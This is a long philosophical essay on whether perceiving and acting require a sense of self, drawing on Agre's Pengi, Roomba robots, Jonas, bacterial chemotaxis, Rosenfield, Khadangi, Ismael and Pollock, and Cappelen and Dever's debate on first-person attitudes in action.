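Pengi does this by picking things out by their role. It registers that a bee is chasing the penguin, or that there is a block next to the penguin that it could kick, regardless of which bee or block it is. A conventional program might instead store the locations of BEE-3 and BLOCK-27. Agre called Pengi's approach *deictic representation*, from the Greek word for pointing.

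This saves a lot of work. Suppose the game has five bees and fifty blocks, and the program should kick a block whenever a bee is lined up on the far side of it. If the program names each bee and block, it needs 5 × 50 = 250 rules, or one general rule and a search through all the pairs. If it uses roles, it needs only one rule: if there is a bee on the other side of the block next to me, kick the block. Nothing in the program has to correspond to the word "me", because a signal that switches on when there is such a bee can trigger the kick directly.

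Pengi is not quite a pure example, though, because the game shows the whole maze from above rather than through the penguin's eyes. The penguin is one of the things in view, as if the player were an agent watching itself through a ceiling camera. To tell whether a bee is close to the penguin, any player has to keep track of where the penguin is on the screen. So something in Pengi has to pick out the penguin, and this is closer to the dot on the phone's map than to anything in Perry's chickens. It still isn't much of a self, because the program only has to identify the penguin as the one the joystick moves, not as the same one it was steering a minute ago.

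The Oddly Influenced podcast episode *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain* compares Pengi's lack of a "big picture" to a diving gannet's. Matthew Ginsberg criticized Marcel Schoppers's "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, and extended his criticism to Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that activity doesn't require plans and that plans are not always useful.

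One worry about settling everything in advance is that the number of possible situations grows quickly. Thirty features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations. Roles help because they treat many situations as one, but only as long as the differences between those situations don't matter. If two bees swap places, Pengi can carry on as before, since both are equally dangerous. But someone who has lent money to one of two identical twins has to keep track of which twin it was, and either twin could be "the person in front of me".

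A player that works entirely by roles therefore can't do everything. But the identity the lender has to keep track of is the borrower's, and she may not need a sense of her own to do that. A cash machine can record that a particular customer owes money without representing which machine it is.

### Robots without a central model

Brooks took a similar approach to robots that move around in the real world. In 1991, he published *Intelligence without Representation*. A later historical review with the same title quotes his claim that the state of the world largely determines what such a robot does, so the robot has no choices to make. Its overall behaviour comes from the interaction of smaller behaviours. Brooks admitted that nothing guaranteed in advance that this would always work, but thought careful design could often make it useful.

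The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company that Brooks co-founded, shows what simple behaviours can achieve. The early models, which Brooks describes in a 2017 essay, had sensors for bumps, drops in the floor and infrared beams, one of which marked a line the robot should not cross. They also measured their battery's voltage and detected when the dirt bin was full. When the battery ran low, a Roomba stopped cleaning and wandered until it found the infrared beacon on its charging station, then lined itself up and parked. Later models also measured how much dirt they were picking up and circled over the same spot if there was a lot.

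As a vacuum cleaner, the robot behaves coherently. It cleans a room, stays off the stairs and gets itself recharged. Several of its sensors measure its own state, such as its battery's voltage. But as with the fuel gauge, nothing in the robot has to represent whose battery it is. Brooks writes that these robots had no awareness of self and didn't know that they were cleaning. Nothing inside them even connected picking up a lot of dirt with having a full bin.

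These robots' limits showed when something went wrong. If one drive wheel failed, an early Roomba kept driving in a circle. Rug tassels could wind around its brushes until it strained in place and shut off.

The circling could be fixed without giving the robot a self, though a defender of the old argument could take it as evidence that a machine with no self soon stops reacting coherently. Brooks reports that engineers dealt with the tassels by making later models detect the extra load on the brushes and run them backwards. A broken wheel could be handled similarly, by checking whether the robot turns when both wheels should be driving it straight ahead. This check would give the robot more information about its own body, and a reason to stop, without giving it any idea of who it is.

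More recent Roombas have an upward-looking camera and build a map. The robot stores features it has seen and estimates how far it has travelled, then corrects its estimated position when it recognises a feature again. It needs these corrections because the direction of a carpet's pile can make its distance estimates wrong by 10 per cent. With the map, the robot can record which areas it has cleaned and spread its limited time over the rest.

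Brooks doesn't think this gives the robot a sense of self, though he considers it plausible that someone could program one into such a machine. But it does give the robot a self-representation in the modest sense that applies to a phone's map, because the robot has to track its own position to know which areas it has covered. An early Roomba didn't need one. It reacted to whatever it was touching or sensing at that moment, and its position affected its behavior only by determining what it touched or sensed.

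The map that Brooks describes is still a poor memory because it doesn't record what happened at each place. A Roomba can free itself from a tassel and drive back into it on the next round, a mistake that he says even very simple animals would avoid. To avoid the tassel, the robot would have to store where it was when its brushes jammed and compare that with where it is now.

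## Living bodies with something at stake

When a Roomba snags on a rug tassel, its owner may be annoyed, but nothing has gone wrong *for* the Roomba. Some defenders of the old argument think computers lack a self for this reason. They define a self as something for which events can turn out well or badly, and they think information means something only to such a self.

### Jonas on metabolism

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed this idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He begins with metabolism, the constant turnover of matter and energy by which a living thing keeps itself going. Unlike a stone, which remains the same lump of matter, an organism lasts by replacing its matter while keeping its organisation. Jonas had already written in *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* that life is "an organizing form which has itself for a goal". A whirlpool in a bath also keeps its shape while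 water runs through it, but it doesn't work to maintain the conditions it depends on, as an organism does.

According to Di Paolo's review *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*, Jonas infers from this that an organism needs fresh matter, though not any particular particles, and so has an interest in how its interactions with its surroundings turn out. Its needs also divide those surroundings into what matters for its survival and what doesn't. Jonas concludes that even the simplest metabolism is a centre of concern.

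Animals have to cross a distance to get what they need. A hungry fox sees a rabbit on the far side of a field and runs towards it. For Jonas, perception and movement let an animal cross that distance, and emotion sustains its effort until the need is met. The fox keeps running because it still wants the rabbit. On this account, perception has meaning for the animal from the start because it serves the animal's needs.

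Jonas uses "identity" to mean being one organism. The organism maintains this identity by its own activity and doesn't have to think about it.

Jonas appeals to our own experience to justify calling metabolism a form of concern and not just chemistry. We know from the inside what it is like to need something. Di Paolo reports Jonas's view that a disembodied god who only observed life could still doubt that organisms have any such inner side. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas thought that our grounds for believing in purposes come from experience and not from scientific explanation. If so, the biology of metabolism doesn't establish by itself that an organism cares about anything. People can reasonably infer from their own hunger that a dog feels hunger too, because it resembles them in many ways. The inference is much weaker for a bacterium, which has a metabolism but no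 nervous system.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson took up this line of thought in cognitive science. In their view, an organism keeps itself alive, so the things it encounters are good or bad for it, and this gives its perceptions their meaning. Varela had helped develop the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which describes a living thing as a network of processes that keeps making its own parts. Di Paolo notes that this closely resembles Jonas's account of metabolism.

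The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, can find its way towards sugar. It swims fairly straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. While it swims, it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has been rising, it tends to swim for longer before tumbling. Its runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than its runs away, and it gradually moves towards higher concentrations.

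The argument from metabolism to meaning then runs:

1. The bacterium keeps itself going by turning sugar into energy and new parts.
2. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, although nothing in a sugar molecule by itself makes it food.
3. So when the bacterium detects more sugar, it detects something that is good for it.
4. So the rise in sugar means something *to* the bacterium.

The first two steps are sound. The third is also true, but the bacterium's receptors respond to a molecule's shape, not its food value. Bacteria even swim towards some chemicals that resemble a sugar but can't be used as food. A defender can say that evolution produced these receptors because the molecules that fit them are usually nourishing. That explains why bacteria have the receptors, but the receptors steer a bacterium the same way whether or not the molecule will do it any good.

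The fourth step follows if "to" means only that sugar affects the bacterium's survival. In that case, the bacterium's relation to the sugar is implicit, like that of Perry's chickens to their corn. But the step doesn't follow if "to" means that the bacterium takes the sugar to be good for itself, because a chemical signal that delays the next tumble doesn't have to represent either the bacterium or its interests.

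So a bacterium has something at stake without having any sense of its identity. It can't need a sense of identity over time either, because when it divides, both new cells can swim up the gradient even though there is no obvious answer to which one is the original.

Varela and Thompson can accept all this, since they can say that a perceiver needs only a living body that keeps itself going, not a sense of its own identity. This version is more plausible than the original, but it no longer supports the claim that a creature must know who it is to react.

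### Whose purposes does a robot serve?

A robot can also maintain itself. A Roomba returns to its charging station when its battery is low, and engineers could build a robot that replaces its own worn parts. If stakes come from self-maintenance, such a robot seems to have some.

Jonas would reply that a goal-seeking machine's purposes are not its own. In Di Paolo's summary, they are "derived" and do not affect what the machine is made of. A missile that misses its target is still a missile, but an animal that repeatedly fails to get food dies. Di Paolo leaves open whether a system without a metabolism could have purposes of its own.

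In *Hegel's phenomenology of the 'animalic soul' and the dementia of sense*, Wandschneider (2022) defends a similar distinction and raises the best objection to it. He holds that whatever an animal perceives has meaning for it in relation to its self-preservation, whereas a self-driving car keeps itself and its passengers safe because its designer wanted it to. The objection is that if the car could maintain itself, it is unclear why it should matter that a designer gave it this ability. Wandschneider admits that it isn't enough to say that the car merely executes a program, because an animal's nervous system also evaluates what it perceives by stored standards, and natural selection is arguably a kind of programming.

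His answer comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who wrote that only a living being feels a lack. A car that can't find a parking space switches to a search routine "unmoved", but a hungry animal feels that it lacks something it needs.

A hungry animal also starts searching, so Wandschneider's difference has to lie in the feeling. Today's cars probably don't feel anything, but this difference concerns consciousness rather than self-preservation, and it doesn't apply to all living things. Wandschneider counts single-celled organisms and meadow flowers as subjects because they preserve themselves, but he attributes a soul in the full sense only to higher animals with conscious perception. A bacterium and a self-maintaining car might therefore both lack the feeling supposed to separate animals from robots.

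Perhaps a goal can be a system's own without any feeling. Whether pursuing the goal keeps the system in existence is a more promising test than whether the system chose it, since no bacterium chose to need sugar. A bacterium that runs out of energy for long enough dies and falls apart, while a Roomba with a flat battery stays intact and works again once someone charges it. Some bacteria are exceptions because they form spores that lie dormant for years and revive when conditions improve. A more reliable difference is that a bacterium makes its own parts, though a robot could in principle do some of this too.

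The test also excludes some animal purposes. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies, although its attack fits the situation. Di Paolo raises a related question about Jonas's theory when he asks whether values such as sex and care for offspring derive from metabolism. If defending the hive is the bee's own purpose even though it kills the bee, then a purpose can be a creature's own without keeping that creature alive. Evolution gave the bee this purpose, so a defender of the test would have to explain why a designer couldn't give a robot a purpose of its own. The defender could say that the colony is the real organism and that its survival is at stake. But then the bee would see the intruder and react to it without being the self that has something to lose.

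### The brain's image of the body

Israel Rosenfield, a physician and historian of ideas, may have given the most direct modern version of the old argument in *The Strange, Familiar, and Forgotten* (1992). In passages quoted by The Marginalian, he writes that people always perceive their surroundings from some point of view, and that they can do so only because the brain creates "a body image, a self" and relates everything else to it.

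He uses "body image" to mean a general idea of the body that the brain keeps revising as bodily sensations change. This image can differ from the actual body. In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) gives the example of people who feel pain in a toe after losing the whole leg.

Rosenfield thinks memory depends on the body image as well. In an earlier book, he rejected the idea that the brain stores and retrieves memories like files. Clancey (1991), in *Review of Rosenfield's The Invention of Memory*, compares this view with the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's account of a tennis stroke. In that account, a player uses what she has learned from earlier strokes to make a new one that suits her present posture and the state of the game, rather than replaying a recorded one. Rosenfield similarly thinks that remembering relates the past to one's present body and situation.

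He contrasts this with computers, which store information without relating it to a self. He says that computers do not become confused when they reach contradictory conclusions or lose part of their memory, and that they never understand what they are doing.

Rosenfield's evidence comes mainly from people with brain damage or injuries. After an accident left the neurologist Oliver Sacks with one leg paralysed and numb, he could see a leg in his bed but couldn't recognise it as his own. This supports part of what Rosenfield says, because it shows that seeing a limb is not enough to know whose it is. Someone who mistakes his own leg for a stranger's may try to push it out of bed and fall out too. But Sacks still perceived the leg *as a leg*. He lacked one piece of self-relative information, and the rest of his perception worked.

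Another patient, Madame I, had lost her normal body image. She couldn't tell where her arms and legs were, kept touching herself to make sure she still existed, and couldn't recall her experiences normally. Rosenfield infers that there are no memories without a sense of self. But the same illness could have caused both problems, without one causing the other.

*The Biology of Consciousness* (Clancey, 1993) discusses a patient who fits the contrast with computers less well. Mr Baud had spent thirteen years in a hospital in La Rochelle and had no specific memory of anything more than about twenty seconds old. He said that he had once visited La Rochelle and had seen his mistress "last Saturday". He saw her every Saturday, so he inferred that he must have seen her then. Clancey compares him to a program that has a stock of definitions and typical events but has been running for only twenty seconds.

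Baud's answer was a reasonable deduction, but it didn't match his actual life. This is some evidence that staying coherent over long periods requires keeping track of one's own past, but it doesn't show that the record must come with a feeling of being oneself. Baud could have corrected his answer using a hospital diary of where he had been each Saturday, if he knew the diary was his and remembered to consult it.

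Searle finds Rosenfield's notions of self-reference and the body image suggestive but not very well explained. He also doubts that Rosenfield is talking about consciousness in general. Rosenfield says newborn babies are "probably not conscious", and Searle thinks he must mean that they lack the coherent, unified consciousness of healthy older people. If so, Rosenfield's cases may show what unifies a person's experience, but a creature could perceive and react without that kind of unity.

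The remark about confusion is also weaker than it looks. Clancey points out that programs do detect and use contradictions. A tax program might find two dates of birth for the same person and prompt the user to pick the right one. The contradiction doesn't trouble the program, but Clancey says Rosenfield hasn't explained why being troubled is essential to forming new goals and values. A body image doesn't obviously separate animals from computers either, because engineers have built robots that model their own bodies.

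Rosenfield's former colleague Gerald Edelman comes closer to requiring that a conscious creature have something at stake. According to Searle, Edelman thinks that such a creature must be able to learn, and that it can learn only if it prefers some things to others, such as warmth to cold. Its nervous system must also distinguish the organism from everything else, which it can do without a concept of the self. Searle objects that a brain could have all the mechanisms Edelman describes and still not be conscious. The more important problem for the old argument is that, although a learning system may well need preferences, its designer can provide them.

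The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio linked consciousness more directly to the body. In his 1999 account, consciousness begins when the brain maps how an object is changing the organism. When someone sees a snake, for instance, her brain must register both the snake and how seeing it is changing her body. She doesn't have to think about herself for this to happen. *The Inflated Self*, which discusses a later book by Damasio, objects that he doesn't show that consciousness requires self-awareness, and that he conflates a minimal self with a much richer one.

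*The Inflated Self* cites an experiment by Rafi Malach in which one group judged their own emotional reactions to pictures, and another group sorted the same pictures into categories as quickly as possible. Brain circuits that people use to examine their own reactions were inhibited during the quick sorting, and the second group rated their self-awareness as low. So people can perceive and classify things while paying little attention to themselves. But consciousness could still depend on mapping changes in the body, because the brain could do that without self-examination.

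Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, has recently argued that consciousness may depend on life itself. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) describes this position, biological naturalism, as giving special weight to how living systems are organised. If Seth is right, programming alone might never make a computer conscious, though the computer could still detect a ball and get out of its way.

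### Who bears the consequences

Khadangi agrees that a system must have something at stake, but he doesn't think it has to be alive. He suggests we ask which physical process would have the experience before we ask whether "the AI" is conscious. A chatbot's name may cover a model, a memory database and several programs running on different machines, even though the user sees one speaker. In his "causal liability" theory, Khadangi looks for a single continuing process that bears the consequences of what it does.

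Such a process has to meet four conditions. It must continue through an unbroken chain of physical causes, though it may pause. It must itself select among alternatives, as when it categorises something or chooses an action, and each selection must change the conditions under which it makes later ones. Finally, the consequences must remain in the same chain, so that a copy can't take them over. Khadangi proposes that a process meeting all four conditions is a candidate for being a subject. He also conjectures, more boldly, that meeting them is necessary and sufficient for the most basic kind of experience.

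This gives him an account of the word "I". He calls it "anchored" when what the speaker is describing will change the future of the process it refers to. He imagines two AI systems, Mirror and Heir, that start in identical states and say they are worried about how a decision will change what they can become. At regular intervals, an operator shuts down the process running Mirror and loads its saved state into a new one. Heir continues as one process, and some of its decisions permanently alter the machinery it will use to make later ones. Both systems can use "I" fluently, but only Heir's is anchored.

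On this theory, a self-model is neither sufficient nor necessary for basic experience. A system could have a detailed self-model without being a process that bears the consequences, and a simple creature could bear them with hardly any access to itself. Khadangi also denies that self-preserving behaviour is the test. A program could act to avoid being switched off even if each of its internal states were replaceable, while a depressed person may not value continuing to live at all.

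Khadangi's theory classifies systems by how they work rather than by whether they are alive. It excludes an ordinary thermostat, because the thermostat's switching doesn't rebuild the organisation that produces its later switching. But if a bacterium meets the conditions, his conjecture implies that it has a minimal form of experience, and he accepts this result. A bacterium seems a reasonable candidate, since it adjusts its receptors to recent sugar levels, which changes how it responds next. A machine that keeps learning in one continuous process might qualify too. Khadangi's conclusion that ordinary chatbots don't qualify applies only if they run on replaceable processes, their memory can be edited from outside, and nothing they do lastingly changes how they will operate.

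Khadangi's own experiments make it hard to use the theory to explain coherent behaviour. In 12 trials with language models, he saved the state of a running computation, ended the process and resumed from the saved state in a new process. The new process reproduced the reference computation exactly, in both its outputs and its measured internal states. Khadangi takes this to show that copying a state is different from continuing the same process. It also shows that replacing the process need not change what the system does.

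The same point applies to the woman on the playing field. If an exact copy replaced her a moment before the ball arrived, the copy would dodge just as well. Being replaced might matter a great deal to the original woman, but it wouldn't make the copy's reaction any worse.

A defender can reply that these are short, controlled cases, and that stakes matter more when a creature faces something new. A designer can't provide a rule for every situation, but a living thing has a standard that applies to all of them, because it either survives or doesn't. This is a good reason to expect evolution to produce flexible animals, but an animal can't check a new object directly against its own survival. It has to go by tastes, pains and preferences that have usually been reliable, which is why a moth may keep circling a lamp. A robot could similarly use a temperature sensor to keep its motor from burning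 out, whether or not a burnt-out motor would be bad for the robot.

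## Whether a designed agent needs an "I"

An engineer who wants a robot to keep its motor from burning out has to make sure it protects its own motor and not another robot's. In the simplest design, she runs a wire from the motor's temperature sensor to its switch, so the sensor controls only that motor. A robot that makes plans may need more than a wire. In *So You Think You Exist?*, the philosophers Ismael and Pollock argue that it needs a symbol that works like the word "I". Pollock also built an artificial reasoner called OSCAR. They ask what a builder would have to put into a robot that could do the intellectual work of a person, rather than searching their own minds for a self.

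Their robot adopts goals, reasons about how to achieve them, and then carries out a plan. So their argument covers only action that comes from reasoning. It doesn't apply to a housefly's steering or an early Roomba's wandering.

### What the builder has to add

They start with a program that plays chess by reasoning about its moves, which real chess programs don't do. Its goal is that Black wins. To plan, it must distinguish the current position from positions that could follow, but the present tense is enough for that. It can store "The position is B" without any symbol for the present moment. It doesn't need a word for its location either, because it deals with only one board and receives the moves through a keyboard.

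Even this program has to be on one side. If it always plays Black, the builder can write "Black wins" into it permanently. If it plays both colours, it needs a setting at the start of each game that specifies which colour is its own, and that setting already serves a small part of the function of "I".

Once the program has to understand how the physical world behaves, it also needs symbols for times so that it can reason about how long things take. It can then use "now" for the current time. No description can replace "now", because any description that picks out the current moment will be picking out a past one a minute later.

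A robot with a moving eye needs "here", because the eye gives directions and distances from its current position. Cameras fixed to the corners of a room can instead give every object a position in the room, using coordinates that several robots could share. With a moving eye, the robot needs "here" for the eye's position, and "in front" and "up" for the directions. It can't define "here" as "two metres from the door", because it would first have to see the door, which means placing it in relation to "here". Having an "I" wouldn't be enough to define these terms. "Here" could perhaps mean "where I am", but "in front of me" relies on a direction that "I" doesn't supply.

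People seem to locate things from more than one "here". If you look over your shoulder at a chair, it is in front of you for sight but behind you for touch. To combine these two locations, a perceiver needs information about how its eyes and body are turned.

A robot with all of this could watch the world and learn its physics without thinking about itself. Ismael and Pollock say such an idle spectator has no obvious use for "I". Kant would disagree if the spectator is meant to experience objects, not just register signals.

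"I" becomes useful when the robot has goals that concern itself. Suppose it should keep its battery charged. The builder could write the goal as "The first type 17 robot has a full battery", which would work as long as that description always picked out the right robot. But if the factory had already made an earlier type 17, the robot would be trying to keep that robot's battery full instead of its own.

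Relying on a description is even riskier in perception. If a robot locates everything in relation to "the robot with the yellow arm", and somebody paints the arm green, it loses its grounds for every belief it formed from what it saw. Ismael and Pollock call such designs "brittle". They conclude that a robot with many goals of its own, in surroundings that neither evolution nor a designer can predict, needs a symbol that refers to it without describing it.

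They think that even a robot with no personal goals would need an "I", because it would still have to judge what it can do. Its skills change, so it has to learn about them from what it has done before. To do that, it must distinguish moving its arm from having its arm moved, and record that *it* was the one trying to move the arm.

Planning also requires beliefs about oneself at different times. A robot that charges its battery tonight for tomorrow's work has to believe that it will be the one working tomorrow. It learns what it can do by remembering what it has done. A complete biography of the robot would not be enough, because the robot, like Lingens in the library, could read it without realizing that it was the robot described.

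This argument is the best reason so far for thinking that behaviour that stays coherent for months requires a sense of identity over time. But a minimal sense seems to be enough, such as a log that marks everything the robot has done with the same symbol and that the robot consults when it plans. The argument doesn't require the robot to feel that it has lasted since yesterday.

Ismael and Pollock, like Baker, hold that nobody can infer first-person beliefs from impersonal facts alone, so in their account the agent's builder gives it a symbol for itself from the start. The label "JP-B4" in Anderson and Perlis's leaking robot is such a symbol.

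### An agent on the ceiling

Ismael and Pollock use a robot spread across a room to test whether an agent must know where it is. This is easy to assume because most creatures that act also perceive from a particular location. The robot's cameras are in the corners of the room, its electronics are in a box on the ceiling, and its hands ride around the floor on small electric carts.

To use its hands, the robot must find out which of the things it sees are its hands. Sensors in the hands report how they are moving, and the cameras show several moving objects. If one object's movements keep matching the sensors' reports, the robot can infer that the object is one of its hands. The sensors must therefore describe movement in spatial terms that the robot can compare with what the cameras show. The robot may then learn that backing its hands up to a wall socket relieves its "hunger", a low charge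 in the hands' batteries.

The robot can do all this without any belief about where it is. It could be where its hands are, or in the box on the ceiling. If the box counts as part of the robot because the robot can't work without it, the city's power station might count too. Ismael and Pollock see no clear boundary, and the robot doesn't have to set one. Even if maintenance staff replace the hands every night, the robot can remember its plan and continue the next day.

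The example shows that an agent can need an "I" without needing a "here". The robot has to record that it is hungry and that it is moving a hand, but not where it is. It does use self-relative information, because it has to know how far its hand is from the socket. But the point from which it sees plays no special role, so perhaps only creatures whose eyes move around with them need to locate themselves as the one looking out at the world.

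### A symbol that may refer to nothing

Once the robot has its symbol, we can ask what the symbol refers to. Ismael and Pollock first consider the moving pointer on a satellite navigation device, which could stand for the device, the device's location or the pointer itself. Drivers find their way equally well on any of these readings, so how they use the pointer doesn't settle which is correct.

Ismael and Pollock then argue that "I" can't refer to the body or any part of it. People take themselves to be at the point they see from, somewhere behind their eyes. A creature with eyes on long stalks might take itself to be a metre in front of its head, where there is only air. They say we can't just tell the creature it is wrong. If it gave up its belief about where it is, it would have to give up beliefs such as "There is an apple in front of me", and then everything else it has learned by looking.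 So if its "I" refers to anything, it refers to something non-physical.

But a builder puts only physical parts and a program into a robot. Adding a non-physical self wouldn't explain anything about how the robot works, and the symbol would work without one. So perhaps the robot's "I" refers to nothing. The robot would still conclude "I exist", and it would find Descartes's argument that whoever thinks must exist as convincing as we do. If people have the same design, perhaps there are no selves at all. Ismael and Pollock call this view "nolipsism". They find the argument for it strong, but they also think nobody can rationally believe "I do not exist", and they say they don't know what to conclude.

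The argument against taking "I" to refer to the body is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper accepts that a perceiver could, in principle, locate things only in relation to "here". If so, the creature with eyes on stalks can still believe that there is an apple in front of here, while accepting that most of its body is a metre further back. Its "I" could refer to the whole animal whose eyes, limbs and hunger the symbol connects. The ceiling robot has vague boundaries, but so does a mountain, and we can still refer to mountains.

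Their other claim, that the symbol would do its job even if it referred to nothing, doesn't depend on this argument. A program operates on the symbols themselves, so what they refer to doesn't affect its next step. This partly supports the old argument, because a flexible planner may need a first-person symbol. But a programmer can supply one, which undermines the claim that computers can't have what they need.

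### Acting on impersonal intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that even planners don't need first-person thoughts. They reject the claim that every explanation of an action is incomplete if it leaves out the agent's first-person beliefs and desires. Because this claim covers every possible action, one possible exception would refute it. They proposed the Action Inventory Model in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) to show that there could be one.

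*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) repeats the model. An agent's impersonal beliefs and desires produce impersonal intentions, such as "François ducks". The agent keeps comparing these intentions with an inventory of actions it can perform, and it acts only when it notices a match.

They apply the model to an example by the philosopher Stephan Torre, in which David's trousers catch fire while Susan stands nearby. Suppose both believe that David's trousers are on fire and that rolling on the ground or using an extinguisher would put the fire out. Both want it out, and neither has any other relevant belief or desire. David and Susan therefore have the same intentions but different inventories.

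| Shared intention | In David's inventory? | In Susan's inventory? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| David drops and rolls | Yes | No | David rolls |
| Susan fetches the extinguisher | No | Yes | Susan fetches it |
| It starts to rain | No | No | Nothing |

David and Susan act differently without either thinking "I am the one on fire". David's inventory doesn't have to be labelled as David's, because it lists what the body connected to it can do. This self-relation is implicit, like that of Perry's chickens, but here it turns beliefs and desires into action. The model therefore covers actions that an agent's reasons explain. It isn't needed to explain reflexes, since nobody thinks a knee jerk requires a first-person belief.

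The model would make bad predictions about people. Suppose that François has lost his memory and hears that François is about to be shot. "François ducks" is in his inventory, so on this model he would duck even if he thinks he is somebody else. Cappelen and Dever call the model a "proof of concept" and say they never meant it to describe how people act, although they suspect that much ordinary human action is impersonal.

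Other proposed models include a god who sees what people want and moves their bodies accordingly, and an absent-minded executive whose assistants bring him a beer whenever he wants one. These are possible in principle, but they rely on someone else to connect the thought to the right body, whereas a builder has to make that connection herself.

Cappelen and Dever describe a robot, Robbie, that uses cameras, microphones and satellite signals to build a map centred on the middle of the earth. The map shows Robbie as one more object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book closest to R, runs its motors until the distance between R and the book is small enough, and moves the book to the table. The designers then give Robbie target maps and let it act when the world comes close enough to matching one of them. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie now acts, although it has no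 idea which object it is.

But "R" differs somewhat from the other labels. Suppose a factory copies Robbie's software into a second robot and forgets to change what "R" tracks. The second robot will plan its route from the first robot's position and may drive into a wall. So "R" has to track the body that the motors move, as "JP-B4" does. By Ismael and Pollock's standard, this makes "R" a kind of "I".

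Cappelen and Dever answer a similar worry by saying that if "first-person" just means "whatever produces action", then action requires first-person states only by definition. This reply seems too quick, because Robbie's symbol for the book also helps to produce action, but nobody would call it first-person. "R" is special because it is connected to Robbie's own motors, and we can ask of any robot whether it has a symbol with that connection.

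Some robots don't need an "I". Cappelen and Dever point out that if a robot's arm is fixed in place, its designers can make the arm move when an object reaches a certain spot. Nothing in the robot has to represent that the arm is at that spot.

The "overrepresentation fallacy" is their name for the mistake of thinking that an agent must represent everything its success depends on. Their example is a baseball player catching a high ball. To reach the right place, he has to run so that the tangent of the angle at which he sees the ball (its height divided by its horizontal distance from him) rises at a constant rate. Suppose the ball moves forward at 15 metres a second and lands after 4 seconds. If we ignore air resistance and the player's height, the ball is about 15, 20 and 15 metres high after 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

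| Where the player stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 15/45 = 0.33 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 15/15 = 1 | Stay |
| 15 metres too far back | 15/60 = 0.25 | 20/45 = 0.44 | 15/30 = 0.5 | Run forwards |
| 15 metres too far forward | 15/30 = 0.5 | 20/15 = 1.33 | Ball is overhead | Run back |

If the rise slows, he should run forwards, and if it speeds up, he should run back. He can do this without knowing what a tangent is or representing where he is standing, as long as his eyes and legs respond to the change in the right way.

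### Hidden abilities and mistaken identities

Torre objects that two people can share an inventory too. Suppose Susan's brain is wirelessly connected, without her knowledge, to the part of David's brain that controls his movements. "David drops and rolls" is now in her inventory and matches one of her intentions, but she still runs for the extinguisher. People with the same impersonal attitudes and abilities can still act differently, and Torre thinks only a difference in first-person beliefs explains why David rolls and Susan doesn't.

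Cappelen and Dever suggest that habit explains why David rolls and Susan runs for help, since David is used to moving his own body and Susan isn't used to moving his. They reject the obvious answer, that Susan doesn't know she can make David roll, because people sometimes do what they believe they can't do. An exhausted runner may be sure she can't finish an ultramarathon, keep going because she wants to finish, and finish. They add that David might also not believe he can drop and roll. He and Susan could then match in their first-person beliefs as well, and he might still roll while she ran for help.

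This directly challenges Ismael and Pollock, who think that a planner has to judge what it can do. The runner shows that a person can act without judging that she can. But she is continuing something she already knows how to do, and a habit is much less help to someone who has to make a new plan. If a door is stuck and only Susan has a crowbar, David should call Susan instead of continuing to push. To work this out, he has to compare what he can do with what she can do. A robot that plans only for itself could do so without marking any actions as its own, but one that divides work with others has to record which tasks are its own.

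José Luis Bermúdez makes a different objection. He holds that an explanation doesn't capture an agent's reasoning if someone could have all the attitudes it mentions and still not act. François could have every attitude in the impersonal explanation of why he ducks and still not duck, because he believes that he isn't François. So impersonal explanations are incomplete. Bermúdez adds that a mistaken belief isn't necessary, since I won't collect a raffle prize if it has never occurred to me that I might have won.

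In reply, Cappelen and Dever point out that some impersonal explanations don't mention the agent. Herman believes that his daughter Nora is in danger, wants her not to be hurt, and believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, so he closes it. This explanation includes nobody whom Herman could fail to recognize as himself.

Cappelen and Dever also say that Bermúdez asks too much of explanations. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is water in the glass. She wouldn't pick it up if she believed that doing so would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but her belief about the water still explains what she does. By Bermúdez's standard, this explanation would be incomplete unless it included the fact that she has no such belief about torture. They think that we assume normal conditions when we explain an action, and that being confused about who one is isn't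 normal.

The comparison isn't exact. Alex would still have a reason to drink, which her belief about torture would outweigh. But if François thought he was Anais, he wouldn't see the threat to François as any reason for *him* to duck. The reply about Herman is stronger, because a parent can close a door without first thinking about who is closing it.

Torre and Bermúdez both write about actions an agent takes because of its beliefs and desires. Even if they are right, a creature could dodge a ball just by responding to how the ball's image grows.

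### Two hikers and a bear

In *De Se Attitudes and Action*, Ninan (2019) defends first-person attitudes without claiming that every action needs one. He finds that claim interesting but sets it aside. He also accepts a criticism of Perry's supermarket story that several philosophers have made. Cappelen and Dever tell a version in which Perry looks for Clark Kent, who is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. Perry changes his behaviour when he realises that they are the same man. His change of mind raises the same puzzle as the original story but does not involve "I".

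Ninan thinks that another of Perry's examples shows what is special about first-person beliefs. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both know who is who, and both want the bear to leave. Al has a belief he could express by saying "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave". We would expect him to roll up, based on a general law that anyone with his belief and desire will, other things being equal, be motivated to do so.

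Many traditional theories treat a belief as a relation to a proposition that is true or false for everybody and that different people can believe. If they are right, Betty can have Al's belief, although she would put it as "If *he* rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave". She also shares his desire. The law then predicts that she will roll up in a ball too, even though she has every reason to run for help. So either Al has a belief that isn't just a relation to an impersonal proposition, or we have to give up the law we used to predict what he would do.

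Cappelen and Dever can say that only Al can perform the action "Al rolls up in a ball". But they report Ninan's point that both hikers can perform the more familiar action of rolling up in a ball, and only Al does. Cappelen and Dever answer that no theory can predict every kind of action from beliefs and desires alone. For example, two people with the same attitudes might differ in whether they act dangerously because only one is in a dangerous place. Under their own law, agents with the same beliefs, desires *and available actions* do the same thing. They add that they can recover nearly the same pattern as Ninan by comparing people's attitudes after removing any mention of the agent.

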